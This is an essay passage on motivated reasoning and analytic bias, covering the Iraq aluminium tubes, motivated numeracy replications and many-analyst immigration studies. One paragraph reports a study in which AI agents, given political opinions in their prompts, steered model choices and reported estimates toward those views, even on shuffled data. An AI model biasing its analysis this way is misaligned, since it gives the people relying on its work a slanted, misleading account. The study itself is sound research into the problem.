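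Iraq said the tubes were for rockets. It would probably have said this whether or not it was true, so the statement should have counted for almost nothing. The Army's analysts called it "a poorly disguised cover story" and treated it as a sign that Iraq knew its nuclear plans had been discovered. If Iraq had admitted to building centrifuges, they would presumably have counted that as confirmation too. But, like Ann with the commentator, they could not reasonably expect every possible answer to make them more certain.

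The cover story could also explain the matching dimensions, since Iraq might have designed its centrifuge around a rocket tube to have an excuse ready. The match would then be no coincidence, and the 5% in the illustration above might become 50%. An analyst who began 90% sure that the tubes were for centrifuges would fall only to 83%. But Iraq would have had to choose a much worse centrifuge for the sake of an excuse that would not have got the tubes through, because all such imports were banned. Jafar Dhia Jafar, who had run Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991, made the same point to his interrogators after the war. An analyst who adopts this more elaborate theory should lower her starting estimate to allow for how unlikely it is.

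A theory of concealment can still be tested if the people who hold it say beforehand what Iraq could not hide. Tens of thousands of centrifuges need buildings, parts and staff. Inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and found no sign of them, and in March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that the tubes were probably unrelated to centrifuges. Each failed search should have made analysts somewhat more confident in Iraq's ability to hide things and somewhat less confident that there was anything to hide. If they make only the first adjustment, no search can count against the theory. Butler was surprised that neither officials nor the intelligence agencies re-examined their evidence in early 2003 as the inspectors kept finding so little.

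### Political pressure

A rival explanation is that the Bush administration wanted a case for war and the analysts supplied one. According to the Arms Control Association's *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES*, officials cited the nuclear interpretation of the tubes in public and played down the dissent from the Energy and State Departments. The Institute for Science and International Security (2003) argued that the administration had exaggerated the threat, but also blamed the agencies for a consensus process that let weak evidence prevail over strong.

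The official inquiries did not find that pressure had changed the analysts' judgments. The Senate Intelligence Committee (2004) concluded that the information available at the time had pointed to rockets. Neither it nor the WMD Commission found evidence that officials had coerced analysts, and Butler found no deliberate distortion in Britain. The timing fits these findings fairly well, since the dispute over the tubes was under way by the summer of 2001, before the September 11 attacks and more than a year before the Estimate.

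However, the WMD Commission relied partly on analysts' own statements that nobody had made them change a judgment. Those statements are good evidence against open bullying but weaker evidence against motivated reasoning, which people usually don't notice in themselves. The commission's full report acknowledged that analysts had worked in an atmosphere that did not encourage scepticism. An Energy analyst who helped to draft the Estimate denied that there had been any direct or indirect pressure, but also told the commission that his department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say Iraq wasn't rebuilding its nuclear programme. Pressure probably doesn't explain how the CIA arrived at its view of the tubes, but it may help to explain why so few people in 2002 challenged the larger assumption that Iraq was rebuilding the programme.

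The political scientist Robert Jervis, who studied the failure for years, thought critics had been too harsh about the general judgment that Iraq had weapons programmes. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) he argued that the judgment was wrong but the most plausible reading of what analysts knew, because Saddam's obstruction made little sense if he had nothing to hide. He thought better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but probably would not have led them to the truth. His argument is persuasive about Iraq's weapons as a whole, and the WMD Commission largely agreed with it. It is less persuasive about the tubes, because that question was mostly technical and one department had published the decisive measurements a year before the Estimate.

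### The remedy taught to analysts

Intelligence agencies already had a method meant to prevent this kind of mistake. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, set out the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses in the CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The analyst draws up a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and marks whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis. She then favours the hypothesis with the fewest inconsistencies, rather than the one with the most support. For the tubes, the table might look like this:

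| Evidence | Centrifuges | Rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Alloy | Consistent | Consistent |
| Exact match with Iraq's rocket tubes | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| Tolerances | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |
| Price | Consistent | Consistent |
| Secrecy | Consistent | Consistent |
| No sign of orders for most other centrifuge parts | Inconsistent | Consistent |

The table favours rockets, which have one inconsistency against three for centrifuges. It also shows that the alloy, price and secrecy don't help distinguish the two explanations. But an analyst who trusted the Army's experts would have marked the alloy, dimensions, tolerances and price as inconsistent with rockets, and might have attributed the missing parts to concealment. The same method would then have supported her mistaken belief that the tubes were for centrifuges.

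Agencies taught the technique for years with little evidence that it worked. In the best-known trial, 50 intelligence analysts, half of them trained in the technique, worked on a problem with four hypotheses and twelve pieces of evidence. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, reported that the trained analysts were slightly less accurate than the others. Their probabilities were also less coherent, for example because they didn't add up to 100%.

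Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, examined how the same analysts had worked. Four-fifths of the untrained group had drawn up a similar table without being told to, and most of the trained group ignored the instruction to count only inconsistencies. Few analysts in either group relied on supporting evidence alone, so the habit the method is meant to correct was already uncommon. The trained analysts were less likely to use information about how common each possibility was beforehand. Dhami and colleagues point out that the method departs from Bayes' rule when some hypotheses start out much more probable than others.

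Other trials have been no more encouraging. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) gave 227 people evidence from sources of varying reliability, which is closer to what analysts face. They found that the method did not make people's probability judgments more coherent. Maegherman and colleagues (2020) tested it on 191 law students investigating a suspect. Students with and without the training mostly looked for evidence that might clear him, and they ended up with similar views of his guilt. Only about a third of the trained students reported using the table.

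Despite these results, the method might still have helped with the tubes. The analysts in the 2018 trial had no ten-year-old assumption to defend and no record of having missed a bomb programme, so there may have been little bias for the method to remove. They also received all the evidence at the start, so the trial could not test whether drawing up a table would have led someone at the CIA to request the Medusa's specifications.

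## The skin cream and gun control problem

Many of the analysts who misread Iraq's aluminium tubes were highly trained but still fitted the evidence to an assumption. One case can't show whether ability usually helps people avoid this mistake. Psychologists have tried to find out by giving people of different ability the same arithmetic problem, sometimes about a harmless subject and sometimes about a political one.

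Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) presented the best-known version in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*. They told some participants about a trial of a new skin rash cream. Rashes often get better or worse on their own, so the trial compared patients who had used the cream for two weeks with patients who hadn't.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got better |
|---|---|---|---|
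| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Participants saw only the four counts, without the percentages. They had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better, or more likely to get worse, than people who didn't.

The cream seems to have done harm, because 75% of users got better (223 of 298), compared with 84% of non-users (107 of 128). The raw counts make the cream look good because far more users got better than got worse (223 against 75), and more than twice as many users as non-users got better (223 against 107). But the first comparison leaves out the patients who went without the cream, and the second ignores the different sizes of the groups.

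Kahan and his colleagues knew from earlier research that most people take one of these two shortcuts, so they chose numbers for which both give the wrong answer. Some participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped. In that version, the correct answer was that the cream worked, and both shortcuts led to the opposite answer.

### The same numbers about guns

Other participants read that a city government was deciding whether to ban people from carrying concealed handguns in public. Their table counted the cities where crime had gone up or down, with and without such a ban. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives a version in which crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 cities without gun control and fell in 21. Crime therefore rose in a smaller share of the cities with gun control (75%) than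 of those without it (84%), though the raw counts suggest at first glance that gun control made crime worse. The same numbers support the opposite conclusion when the headings are swapped.

(A careful reader might object that cities with a crime problem are more likely to pass a ban. But the question only asked which group of cities was more likely to see crime go up or down, so the objection doesn't change the right answer.)

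Each of the 1,111 American adults in the sample saw one of the four tables and took a nine-question test of numeracy, the ability and disposition to reason with quantitative information. The average score was 3.7. Overall, 59% of participants misread their table. This is worse than random guessing, as one would expect if most of them took the shortcuts.

People's numeracy affected how well they read the table about skin cream, but their politics did not. Among those who got at least seven of the nine numeracy questions right, 75% read the table correctly when it was about skin cream, but only 57% did when it was about guns.

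The study became famous for finding that the most numerate partisans were the most divided about what the table showed. Among partisans with a numeracy score of three, those who would welcome the correct answer were 25 percentage points more likely to find it than those who wouldn't. Among those with a score of seven, the gap was 45 points.

Kahan and colleagues tested two explanations of why the public stays divided over scientific facts. One is that people are bad at understanding evidence, in which case the division should shrink as numeracy rises. The other, which they favour, is that people read evidence in ways that keep them on good terms with their own group. A single voter's opinion about handguns has almost no effect on crime, but she may lose friends, or even work, if the people around her find it offensive. Numerate people have as much to lose as anyone else, and they are better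 able to find support for what their group believes.

Kahan and his colleagues think this happens only on the rare questions where a factual belief has become a sign of loyalty to a group. Americans do not divide by party over whether antibiotics work, for example, and on questions like that the researchers expect people with more scientific ability to use the evidence better.

### Stopping at the welcome answer

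In their account, people first take a shortcut to the wrong answer. They stop there if they like it. Otherwise, they look at the table again, and the numerate ones discover their mistake. Similarly, when Edwards and Smith timed students reading arguments, the students spent longer on those whose conclusions they disliked.

If people do work this way, the gap will widen with skill even when skilled people are no more partisan than others. Suppose that everyone rechecks an unwelcome first answer 80% of the time and a welcome one 40% of the time. A weak calculator who finds the right answer on 25% of rechecks will be right 20% of the time when the correct answer suits her and 10% of the time when it doesn't. For a strong calculator who succeeds on 90% of rechecks, the figures are 72% and 36%. The gap has grown from 10 points to 36. (These numbers are invented.)

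The strong calculator in this example is more accurate than the weak one in both cases. The real data showed a similar pattern. When the correct answer suited their politics, numerate people did much better than others, by 21 points among conservatives and 32 among liberals. When it didn't, their advantage was only 3 and 11 points respectively, which could be due to chance. Ohio State University's *Ellen Peters and colleagues featured in The Boston Globe* (2013) reproduces the newspaper's headline, "Better arithmetic is no match for partisan politics". The headline is roughly fair, but a reader could easily take it to mean that being good at maths makes people worse at reading political data, which the study did not find.

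*Where is the motivation in motivated numeracy* (2024), a philosophy paper, reconstructs the mechanism and concludes that it isn't motivated reasoning, because the motivation affects whether people recheck a table and doesn't bias how they reason about it. A conservative who rechecks a table because she dislikes its apparent result, and then reads it correctly, has reasoned well. Her fault, if she has one, is that she wouldn't have rechecked it if she had liked the apparent result.

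The estimate of how much the gap widened was also imprecise. The difference between 45 and 25 is 20 points, with a margin of error of 16, so the data are consistent with a real difference of anywhere from 4 to 36 points.

### Attempts to repeat the result

An early attempt to replicate the effect had only 55 participants, few of them conservative, though each solved several problems. Cristina Ballarini and Steven Sloman reported in a 2017 conference paper that they had failed to replicate it. *Failure of failure to replicate*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, reprints their emails with Kahan. He argued that a study so small, with so little variety in politics and numeracy, could not test his result, and that readers would take it as a failed replication anyway. One of the two researchers agreed that they "didn't fail to replicate any specific study" of his, but later stood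 by the paper's wording. Kahan had the stronger argument, because the effect depends on comparing numerate liberals with numerate conservatives, and a sample of 55 can't contain many of either.

The objection has less force against later studies. The topic was climate change in Matthew Nurse and Will Grant's Australian study (2019) and refugees in Therese Lind and colleagues' Swedish study (2022). *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) asked mostly British participants whether a stricter entry policy reduced radicalization among immigrants. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022) asked Americans about masks, lockdowns, vaccines and the drug hydroxychloroquine. The largest of these tests, *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro,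 Tappin and Rand, 2023), covered gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes. The table also includes Kahan and Ellen Peters's 2017 repeat of the original study.

| Study | Participants | More accurate when the answer suited them? | Bigger gap among the numerate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahan and colleagues, original | 1,111 | Yes | Yes |
| Kahan and Peters | 1,596 | Yes | Yes |
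| Nurse and Grant | 504 | Yes | Yes |
| Lind and colleagues | 1,015 | Yes | No |
| Connor and colleagues | 746 | Yes | No |
| Maguire and colleagues | 1,500 | No | No |
| Stagnaro and colleagues | 2,355 | Yes | No |

Studies have fairly consistently found that people read data more accurately when it suits their politics. The claim that numeracy makes this worse has found little support outside the original team. In *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information*, Baker, Patel and colleagues (2020) also found that people did better when the answer suited them, regardless of numerical skill, but more numerate people were more accurate whether or not the answer suited them.

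Researchers don't always agree about which studies count as failed replications. Connor and colleagues say they reproduced "the motivated numeracy effect" because people's worldviews affected how they read the table. Stagnaro and colleagues list the same study as a failure because the effect was no stronger among numerate people. Researchers also differ over *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), by Emil Persson and colleagues, who published their plan before collecting data. Maguire and colleagues, three of whom had worked on that replication, say it did not support the idea that numerate people are more biased. Stagnaro and colleagues call its results mixed.

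Some of the failed replications have weaknesses of their own. Connor and colleagues planned for 1,600 participants but could afford fewer than half that number. They also had everyone spend ten minutes researching the topic online before seeing the table. Their numeracy test had only seven questions and the average score was 5.4, so it can't have been very good at telling the highly numerate from the fairly numerate. Maguire and colleagues excluded 681 of the 2,227 people they recruited for failing attention checks.

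The 2023 study is harder to dismiss. Kahan and Peters had suggested that other teams failed because they used small convenience samples. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore used a panel that represents the US population, after checking with one of the original researchers that it would meet this criticism. They kept the original numbers in their tables.

Participants were 9.3 points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. More numerate people were also more accurate, and their advantage was almost the same whether the answer was welcome or unwelcome (0.111 and 0.110 in the regression). Any average effect of numeracy on the size of the political gap across these five issues is probably small.

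The results for single issues are less certain because each participant saw only one, leaving about 470 people per issue. On gun control, the subject of the original study, the pattern was reversed. People in the lower half for numeracy were 19 points more accurate when the answer suited them, while people in the upper half were only 2 points more accurate. On taxes, the gap was larger among more numerate people. Neither pattern was strong enough to rule out chance, and with five issues, some would probably differ from the average anyway.

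### Politics or prior belief

Even if the original result had replicated every time, it might not have shown that people were protecting their group. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2021), in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning*, argue that studies like this use people's politics as a stand-in for a motive, but politics also predicts what they already believe. A liberal who thinks gun bans reduce crime may recheck a table that seems to show the opposite because it looks wrong to her, as she would recheck a restaurant bill that was twice what she expected. Numerate people could show a wider gap simply because they rely more on their prior beliefs.

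The original data contain a hint of this. Overall, participants were about 26 points better at reading the gun table when it showed that bans increased crime, even after allowing for their politics. Kahan and his colleagues suggest that many participants, whatever their politics, expected a ban not to work. If so, an expectation unrelated to party made about as much difference overall as party did among the less numerate.

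One table in the COVID-19 study compared how common a dry cough was in COVID patients and in flu patients, a question the researchers chose because it wasn't political. Half the versions showed that the cough was more common with COVID and half that it was less common, but on average 86% of participants said it was more common. Maguire and her colleagues found no difference between Democrats and Republicans on any of the COVID topics, and think people were relying on prior beliefs.

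Kahan has replied that a person's loyalties can shape both her priors and how she reads new evidence, so finding that the two go together doesn't rule out a motive. Experiments on partisans can rarely settle whether motives or priors are responsible. Stagnaro and colleagues tried to separate them by asking people beforehand what they believed about the issue. With these beliefs taken into account, people were still 8.1 points more accurate when the answer suited their politics, and another 6.1 points more accurate when it matched what they already believed. Neither effect depended on numeracy, which is some evidence against the suggestion by Tappin and his colleagues that numerate people defer more to their priors. Two of the three researchers on Stagnaro's study had made that suggestion themselves. The remaining political effect is some evidence of a motive, although a short set of questions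 may not capture everything people believed.

Prior beliefs are also less of an excuse here than in the death penalty experiments, where a surprising result could be a fair reason to doubt a study. Participants in this experiment were asked only what the numbers showed. Someone who is certain that gun bans reduce crime can still correctly read a table that shows the opposite, and conclude that the study must be flawed. Some participants may have done this and then ticked the answer they believed, in which case the experiment overstates how badly they read the table.

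Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, tested whether people interpret political data more fairly when it is easier to read. They used a table about whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms increased support for Islamic extremism. Participants answered once, then saw the table again with some help. Explaining how to do the calculation reduced the bias only slightly, but adding the percentages reduced it substantially. Seeing the problem twice may also have helped, but it can't account for the whole effect, because people given the calculation instructions saw it twice too.

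This fits the idea that people turn to their existing beliefs when evidence is hard to interpret. Baker and colleagues had used simpler numbers, which barely reduced the bias. Gustafsson and colleagues point out that people still had to realize they needed percentages and then work them out. Many real disputes have no equivalent of a percentage column, because people disagree about which calculation would settle them.

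### What ability does to bias

Popular accounts often merge three claims: that intelligence removes this bias, that it leaves the bias unchanged, and that it makes the bias worse. They are easy to confuse because someone can become more accurate without becoming less biased. Suppose one reader interprets 40% of tables correctly when the answer suits her politics and 30% when it doesn't, while a more numerate reader gets 70% and 60%. The second reader makes far fewer mistakes, but her accuracy still falls by 10 points when the answer doesn't suit her politics.

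The 2023 results fit this pattern, as does much of the research on myside bias, the tendency to evaluate and produce arguments in favour of one's own opinions. Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak reviewed that research in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (2013) and found that the size of the bias was only very weakly related to intelligence. In one experiment, students were more willing to ban a dangerous German car from American roads than to have Germany ban an equally dangerous American one. Students with higher cognitive ability showed about as much bias as the rest.

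In an earlier study, *Natural myside bias is independent of cognitive ability* (2007), Stanovich and West asked more than 1,400 university students to rate factual claims that touched on their own lives, such as whether second-hand smoke is harmful. Smokers accepted that it is harmful less readily than non-smokers did, and the difference was hardly any smaller among students with higher cognitive ability. University students vary less in ability than the general public, which could hide a modest relationship between ability and bias. But in similar student samples, those with higher ability do make fewer errors of many other kinds, such as ignoring how common something is to begin with or accepting an invalid argument because its conclusion is true.

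Numerate people solve the skin cream problem more often. Kahan and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people who scored highly on the cognitive reflection test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong, did better on similar problems. Ability helps people avoid shortcuts, but it does much less to make them equally careful with welcome and unwelcome results.

One likely reason is that people can use the same skills to correct a mistake or defend it. A numerate conservative can use percentages to find out that her first impression of a table of gun-control data was wrong. In an argument, she can use the same training to point out that a study's sample is small or that the cities differ in other ways. If she looks for such flaws only in studies she dislikes, her skill will make her view harder to change but no more likely to be true.

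How much each use matters probably depends on the task. A table with a single right answer leaves little room to defend a mistaken view, which may be why more numerate people were better at reading tables with unwelcome results in most of the later studies. There is much more room in an argument about values or a messy body of research. So clever people may still be better than others at defending a mistaken view in open debate, even though the gun control result failed to replicate.

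Skill at solving a problem also helps only if a person notices the problem. A numerate reader may recognize the trap in the skin cream table because she has seen similar puzzles before. She has no similar cue when she doesn't look hard enough at an argument she agrees with, and intelligent people don't seem to be much better than others at noticing their own bias.

The evidence therefore best fits the second claim, that intelligence leaves the bias unchanged. The political gap that remains among numerate people is evidence against the claim that intelligence removes the bias. One team found good support for the claim that intelligence makes the bias worse, and an Australian team found some, but most later tests went against it. The second claim describes an average, though, and intelligence may well reduce the bias on some questions and increase it on others.

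### Open-minded thinking

A person's willingness to consider that she might be wrong is different from her cognitive ability. Psychologists measure this willingness with questionnaires on actively open-minded thinking, which ask, for example, whether people should take into account evidence that goes against their beliefs. One would reasonably expect those who agree to show less myside bias.

In Stanovich and West's 2007 study, thinking dispositions predicted the size of the bias about as poorly as ability did. Kahan and Jonathan Corbin reported in *A Note on the Perverse Effects of Actively Open-Minded Thinking on Climate-change Polarization* (2016) that people who scored higher on open-mindedness were more politically divided on climate change. That does not show they were more biased, because people who enjoy considering arguments may also read more about climate change, and what they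 read may depend on their politics.

The questionnaires are also limited because someone can sincerely agree that people should consider opposing evidence and still not do it. Kahan and his colleagues accept that some people may have a disposition that protects them from political bias, but they think such people are rare and that the disposition is distinct from numeracy and scientific literacy.

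### Knowing the subject

Unlike general ability or open-mindedness, knowledge of a subject changes what a person has reason to believe. An engineer is right to dismiss an unwelcome claim about a perpetual motion machine in five seconds, even though a layman might consider it for much longer. But knowledge also gives people objections to raise, and Taber and Lodge used this to explain the strong bias they found among people who knew the most about politics.

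Surveys seem to support this. Kahan and his colleagues cite several in which the Americans with the most education or scientific knowledge were the most divided by party over climate change or nuclear power. But these surveys can't show how the division arose. People who follow politics closely know what their party thinks, and may have learned different facts from different sources, so they could disagree more even if they read each piece of evidence as fairly as anyone else.

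The pattern isn't universal either. McPhetres, Bago and Pennycook found very little partisan disagreement on most of the supposedly divisive scientific issues they examined. People who reasoned better were generally more likely to hold pro-science beliefs, and the researchers saw very little sign of motivated reasoning. Climate change may be an unusual case that researchers study often because people disagree about it so much.

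To find out how knowledge affects people's attitudes, researchers have to give it to some people and not to others. Michael Stagnaro, who led the 2023 replication, and Eran Amsalem argue in *Factual knowledge can reduce attitude polarization* (2025) that knowledge can bring people's attitudes closer together. The effect may depend a good deal on which facts people learn. The US Army's specialists, for example, knew plenty about rockets in general but didn't know the dimensions of the one Iraq was already making.

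## One immigration dataset and some seventy research teams

The gun control table had one right answer, which a careful reader could find with two divisions. Social scientists usually work with data that leave much more to their judgment. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) gave 161 researchers in 73 teams the same survey data and question to see whether they would reach the same answer. Researchers call this a many-analyst study.

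The question was whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. It might reduce support if people are less willing to pay for benefits that go to newcomers, or increase it if people who fear competition for jobs want more protection from the state. Both explanations sound reasonable, like those about bold and cautious firefighters.

The data came from the International Social Survey Programme, which has asked people in many countries what their governments should provide. Six of its questions covered jobs, health care, pensions, unemployment, housing and redistribution. The organisers supplied answers from 31 mostly rich countries, collected in up to five rounds between 1985 and 2016, along with yearly figures on immigration.

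Of the participants, 83% had taught data analysis and 70% had published on the topic or on a relevant method. The organisers promised co-authorship to everyone who finished, whatever they found, so nobody needed a striking result. Each team first reproduced part of an earlier study, which had mostly failed to support the hypothesis. The teams then designed their own analyses and submitted plans before running them.

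In the end, 71 teams produced 1,253 estimates. About a quarter were negative and statistically significant, meaning that more immigration went with less support for social policy. Another 16.9% were positive and significant, and the rest were too close to zero to tell. Some teams gave separate verdicts for two measures of immigration, which made 89 verdicts in all. Of these, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it, and 12 held that the data could not test it. (The paper gives the share in support as 28.5%, but 23 of 89 is 25.8%.)

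The teams also interpreted their numbers differently. The share of a team's results that statistically supported its verdict explained only about a third of the variation in verdicts.

### Two sound analyses with opposite signs

Analysts can reach different results without any misconduct, because they have to make many choices. An analyst has to decide which of the six survey questions to use, and whether to combine them. She can measure immigration by how many immigrants live in a country (the stock) or by how many more arrive than leave each year (the flow). She also has to choose the countries and years, which other differences between people and places to adjust for, and the type of statistical model. Breznau and his colleagues counted 166 such decisions, a figure that includes a few characteristics of the teams themselves, and no two submitted models were identical.

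An invented example shows how one choice can reverse the answer. Suppose the data cover two countries in two years, and "support" is the share of people who want the government to provide health care.

| | Immigrants, 1996 | Immigrants, 2016 | Support, 1996 | Support, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 5% | 6% | 70% | 70% |
| Country B | 15% | 20% | 50% | 54% |

One analyst compares the countries and finds that B has more immigrants and less support in both years. A line fitted through all four observations falls by about 1.3 points of support for each extra point of immigrant share. Another analyst compares the changes between the two years. Immigrant share and support both rose by four points more in B than in A, so each extra point of immigrant share goes with one more point of support.

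Both analysts can defend their choice. The first can't tell whether B's low support comes from immigration or from something else about B, such as its history. The second avoids that problem, because a country's history before 1996 is the same in both years. But she discards most of the variation in the data, and she must assume that nothing else affecting support, such as a recession, changed more in B than in A. Statisticians call her method a model with country and year fixed effects.

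Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, recorded this choice as it happened. They gave the immigration question to AI agents, language models that write and run their own analysis code. They instructed each agent to analyse the data rigorously, and included a short paragraph stating either a pro-immigration or an anti-immigration view. Two agents given opposite views ran simple models and got nearly the same small negative estimates. The anti-immigration agent wrote in its log that the estimates showed immigration lowers support. The pro-immigration agent attributed them to differences between countries and proposed adding country and year fixed effects next.

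The objection is a good one but, as with the death penalty studies, it came up only where the result was unwelcome.

Each agent fitted 100 models over ten rounds and then chose one to report. In the first round, the two groups' estimates were nearly the same. They diverged as the results came in, and the final choice widened the gap further. The estimates diverged even on shuffled data in which immigration had no connection to people's attitudes.

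This would be hard to spot in the finished reports. Miao and colleagues asked people with doctoral-level training in statistics to review 40 analyses on this and three other questions, and in 31 of them most reviewers found no major error. The reviewers often disagreed with one another, so passing is a fairly weak standard. The experiment also shows how a language model responds to an opinion given as an instruction, and a sociologist's own opinions may affect her work differently.

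### How far the teams disagreed

The two analysts in the example were arguably answering different questions. One asked whether countries with more immigrants have weaker support for social policy, and the other what happens when a country's immigrant population grows. The hypothesis allowed both. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), which describes a rerun of the task with AI, gives the long form of the hypothesis, which is that a "greater stock, or a greater increase in the stock" of foreigners reduces support.

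The sociologist Per Engzell made this one of his main criticisms in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* (2023). He argued that the teams had tested several hypotheses and that it would be remarkable if the results had not varied. He also pointed out that most estimates lay in a narrow range around zero, as they had in the earlier study, and that much of the variation was between models from the same team. The earlier study had reported 174 estimates, some negative and some positive.

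Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, put the differences between teams at 11.2% of the total variation, which supports Engzell's point about where most of the spread came from. But they rightly replied that these differences matter because a published paper usually has one main conclusion, and on this question that conclusion depended on which team wrote the paper. A single paper supporting the hypothesis is therefore weaker evidence than its statistics suggest, since another competent team could have used the same survey to reject the hypothesis.

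Breznau and his colleagues had hoped to explain the spread by recording every step the teams took, but they mostly failed. The decisions they could test, together with the researchers' characteristics, left 95.2% of the variation in estimates unexplained. Expertise, attitudes to immigration and prior belief in the hypothesis all made little difference. They concluded that most of the variation came from many small, idiosyncratic choices.

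### Whether politics influenced the estimates

Nate Breznau later changed his mind about whether researchers' attitudes influenced their results. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, *Science Advances*, January 2026) reanalysed the same estimates and reported that teams tended to find results that suited their politics.

Before the teams began, the organisers asked each researcher whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Borjas and Breznau classed 31 teams as pro-immigration and nine as anti-immigration, with the rest in between. They tested whether a team's position predicted its estimates, allowing for its size, skills, experience and academic disciplines.

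Unlike the main 2022 analysis, they deliberately did not adjust for how each team had built its model, because doing so could hide bias. If pro-immigration teams tend to compare changes over time and anti-immigration teams tend to compare countries, politics will seem to make no difference among teams that made the same choice, even though it influenced that choice.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the adjustments. The estimates use standard deviations for both immigration and policy support.

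| | Anti-immigration teams | Moderate teams | Pro-immigration teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate, unadjusted | −0.019 | −0.008 | 0.014 |
| Difference from moderate teams, adjusted | −0.057 | – | +0.027 |

The unadjusted gap between the anti-immigration and pro-immigration extremes is small, at 0.033. The adjusted gap is about 0.085, with a standard error of 0.031. Based on the adjusted gap, replacing an anti-immigration team with a pro-immigration one would move the expected estimate from the 16th percentile to the 63rd. Anti-immigration teams were also 27 percentage points more likely to report a large, significant negative effect, though that figure has a wide margin of error.

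Five decisions seemed to account for about two-thirds of the adjusted gap:

- whether to combine the survey questions into one score
- whether to measure immigration as a stock or a flow
- whether to model differences between countries and years as a separate level
- whether to include every country
- whether to include the 2016 survey

No single decision mattered much, but only anti-immigration teams used the combinations of decisions with the lowest average estimates, and only pro-immigration teams used those with the highest. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because there were 58 combinations and only 71 teams, so some combinations were probably used by just one or two teams. The average for such a combination is largely those teams' own results, so if their results matched their politics, the average would too.

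Other participants had rated descriptions of the models without knowing which teams had built them or what results they produced. On average, they rated moderate teams' models highest and pro-immigration teams' models lowest. Borjas and Breznau suggest that the raters may have preferred conventional models, which are not necessarily the best.

If the effect is real, it seems to come more from what researchers wanted to find than from what they already believed. The organisers had also asked researchers whether they thought the hypothesis was true, and Borjas and Breznau found much the same effect of politics after controlling for the answers. But it isn't obvious which result each side would want. A reader commenting on *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post about the dispute, pointed out that some libertarians favour immigration partly because they hope it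 will reduce support for welfare programmes.

The later paper also overturns less of the earlier one than it may seem to. The full adjusted model, which includes skills and disciplines as well as politics, explains only about 7% of the variation in estimates, so most of the variation had other causes even if Borjas and Breznau are right.

### The argument over four teams

Adjusting for the teams' models can't fully explain why the 2022 study missed the effect, because that study also found no significant simple correlation between attitudes and estimates. Borjas and Breznau acknowledge that the large effect appears once they adjust for academic discipline. Without that adjustment, differences between disciplines could hide the effect. If sociologists, for example, were more favourable to immigration but also used methods that tend to give lower estimates, the two tendencies could cancel out.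 Comparing sociologists with other sociologists would avoid this problem.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the numbers but rejected the conclusion. They argue that a coding error effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams, all of which went against the claim of bias. The adjustment compares teams within a disciplinary category, and according to the blog post, each of these teams was alone in its category, so its estimates contributed nothing. When Auspurg and Brüderl changed the categories to include the four teams, the effect was no longer statistically significant. It also disappeared when they measured and weighted the estimates as the 2022 study had.

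In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) say that the claim of a coding error is false and that no correction is needed. The criticism and the reply both appeared as discussion papers from the Institute for Replication, so the published article still stands, but the dispute is unresolved.

Each side also ran many versions of the analysis. Borjas and Breznau tried 883 and found an effect of politics in 88% of them, using a lenient threshold for significance. Auspurg and Brüderl tried 84 and found an effect in only three of them. Each count is weaker evidence than it looks, because every version uses the same 71 teams, including the same nine anti-immigration teams.

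The evidence for political bias in this experiment therefore seems weak. An effect that depends on how one classifies four teams needs confirmation from new data, and Borjas and Breznau call their analysis exploratory. But the researchers' politics may still have made a difference. With so few anti-immigration teams, the study could easily miss a moderate bias, and some researchers may have hidden unpopular views from the organisers.

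In a preprint of their reply, Breznau and Borjas (2026) suggested that Auspurg and Brüderl's work might be biased too, because the pair had rechecked more than ten studies and found every one of them fragile. That is possible, but Auspurg and Brüderl may instead choose studies that already look doubtful. Their record doesn't settle how to classify the four teams.

### Red cards in football

In an earlier study, Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams to use the same data to test whether football referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Breznau and colleagues report that the teams used 29 different models and got estimates ranging from modestly negative to strongly positive. The analysts' prior beliefs did not explain the differences.

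This is some evidence that analysts can disagree widely without bias, on a question many people feel strongly about. With only 29 teams, though, the study could have missed a modest effect. Similar variation occurs outside social science. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes*, a review of research reforms, describes 70 teams who tested nine hypotheses on the same brain scans. No two teams prepared the images in the same way, and the differences affected their conclusions.

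### What the proposed remedies can reach

Preregistration means filing a plan for the analysis before seeing the results, which prevents a researcher from trying twenty models and reporting the one she likes. Holding each AI agent to its first models would probably have removed most of the gap between the agents, since it was close to zero in the first round. But the human teams all filed plans and still disagreed, because different teams can plan different analyses. The survey data were also public, and every team had already worked with part of them, so some teams may have had a good idea of what their plans would produce.

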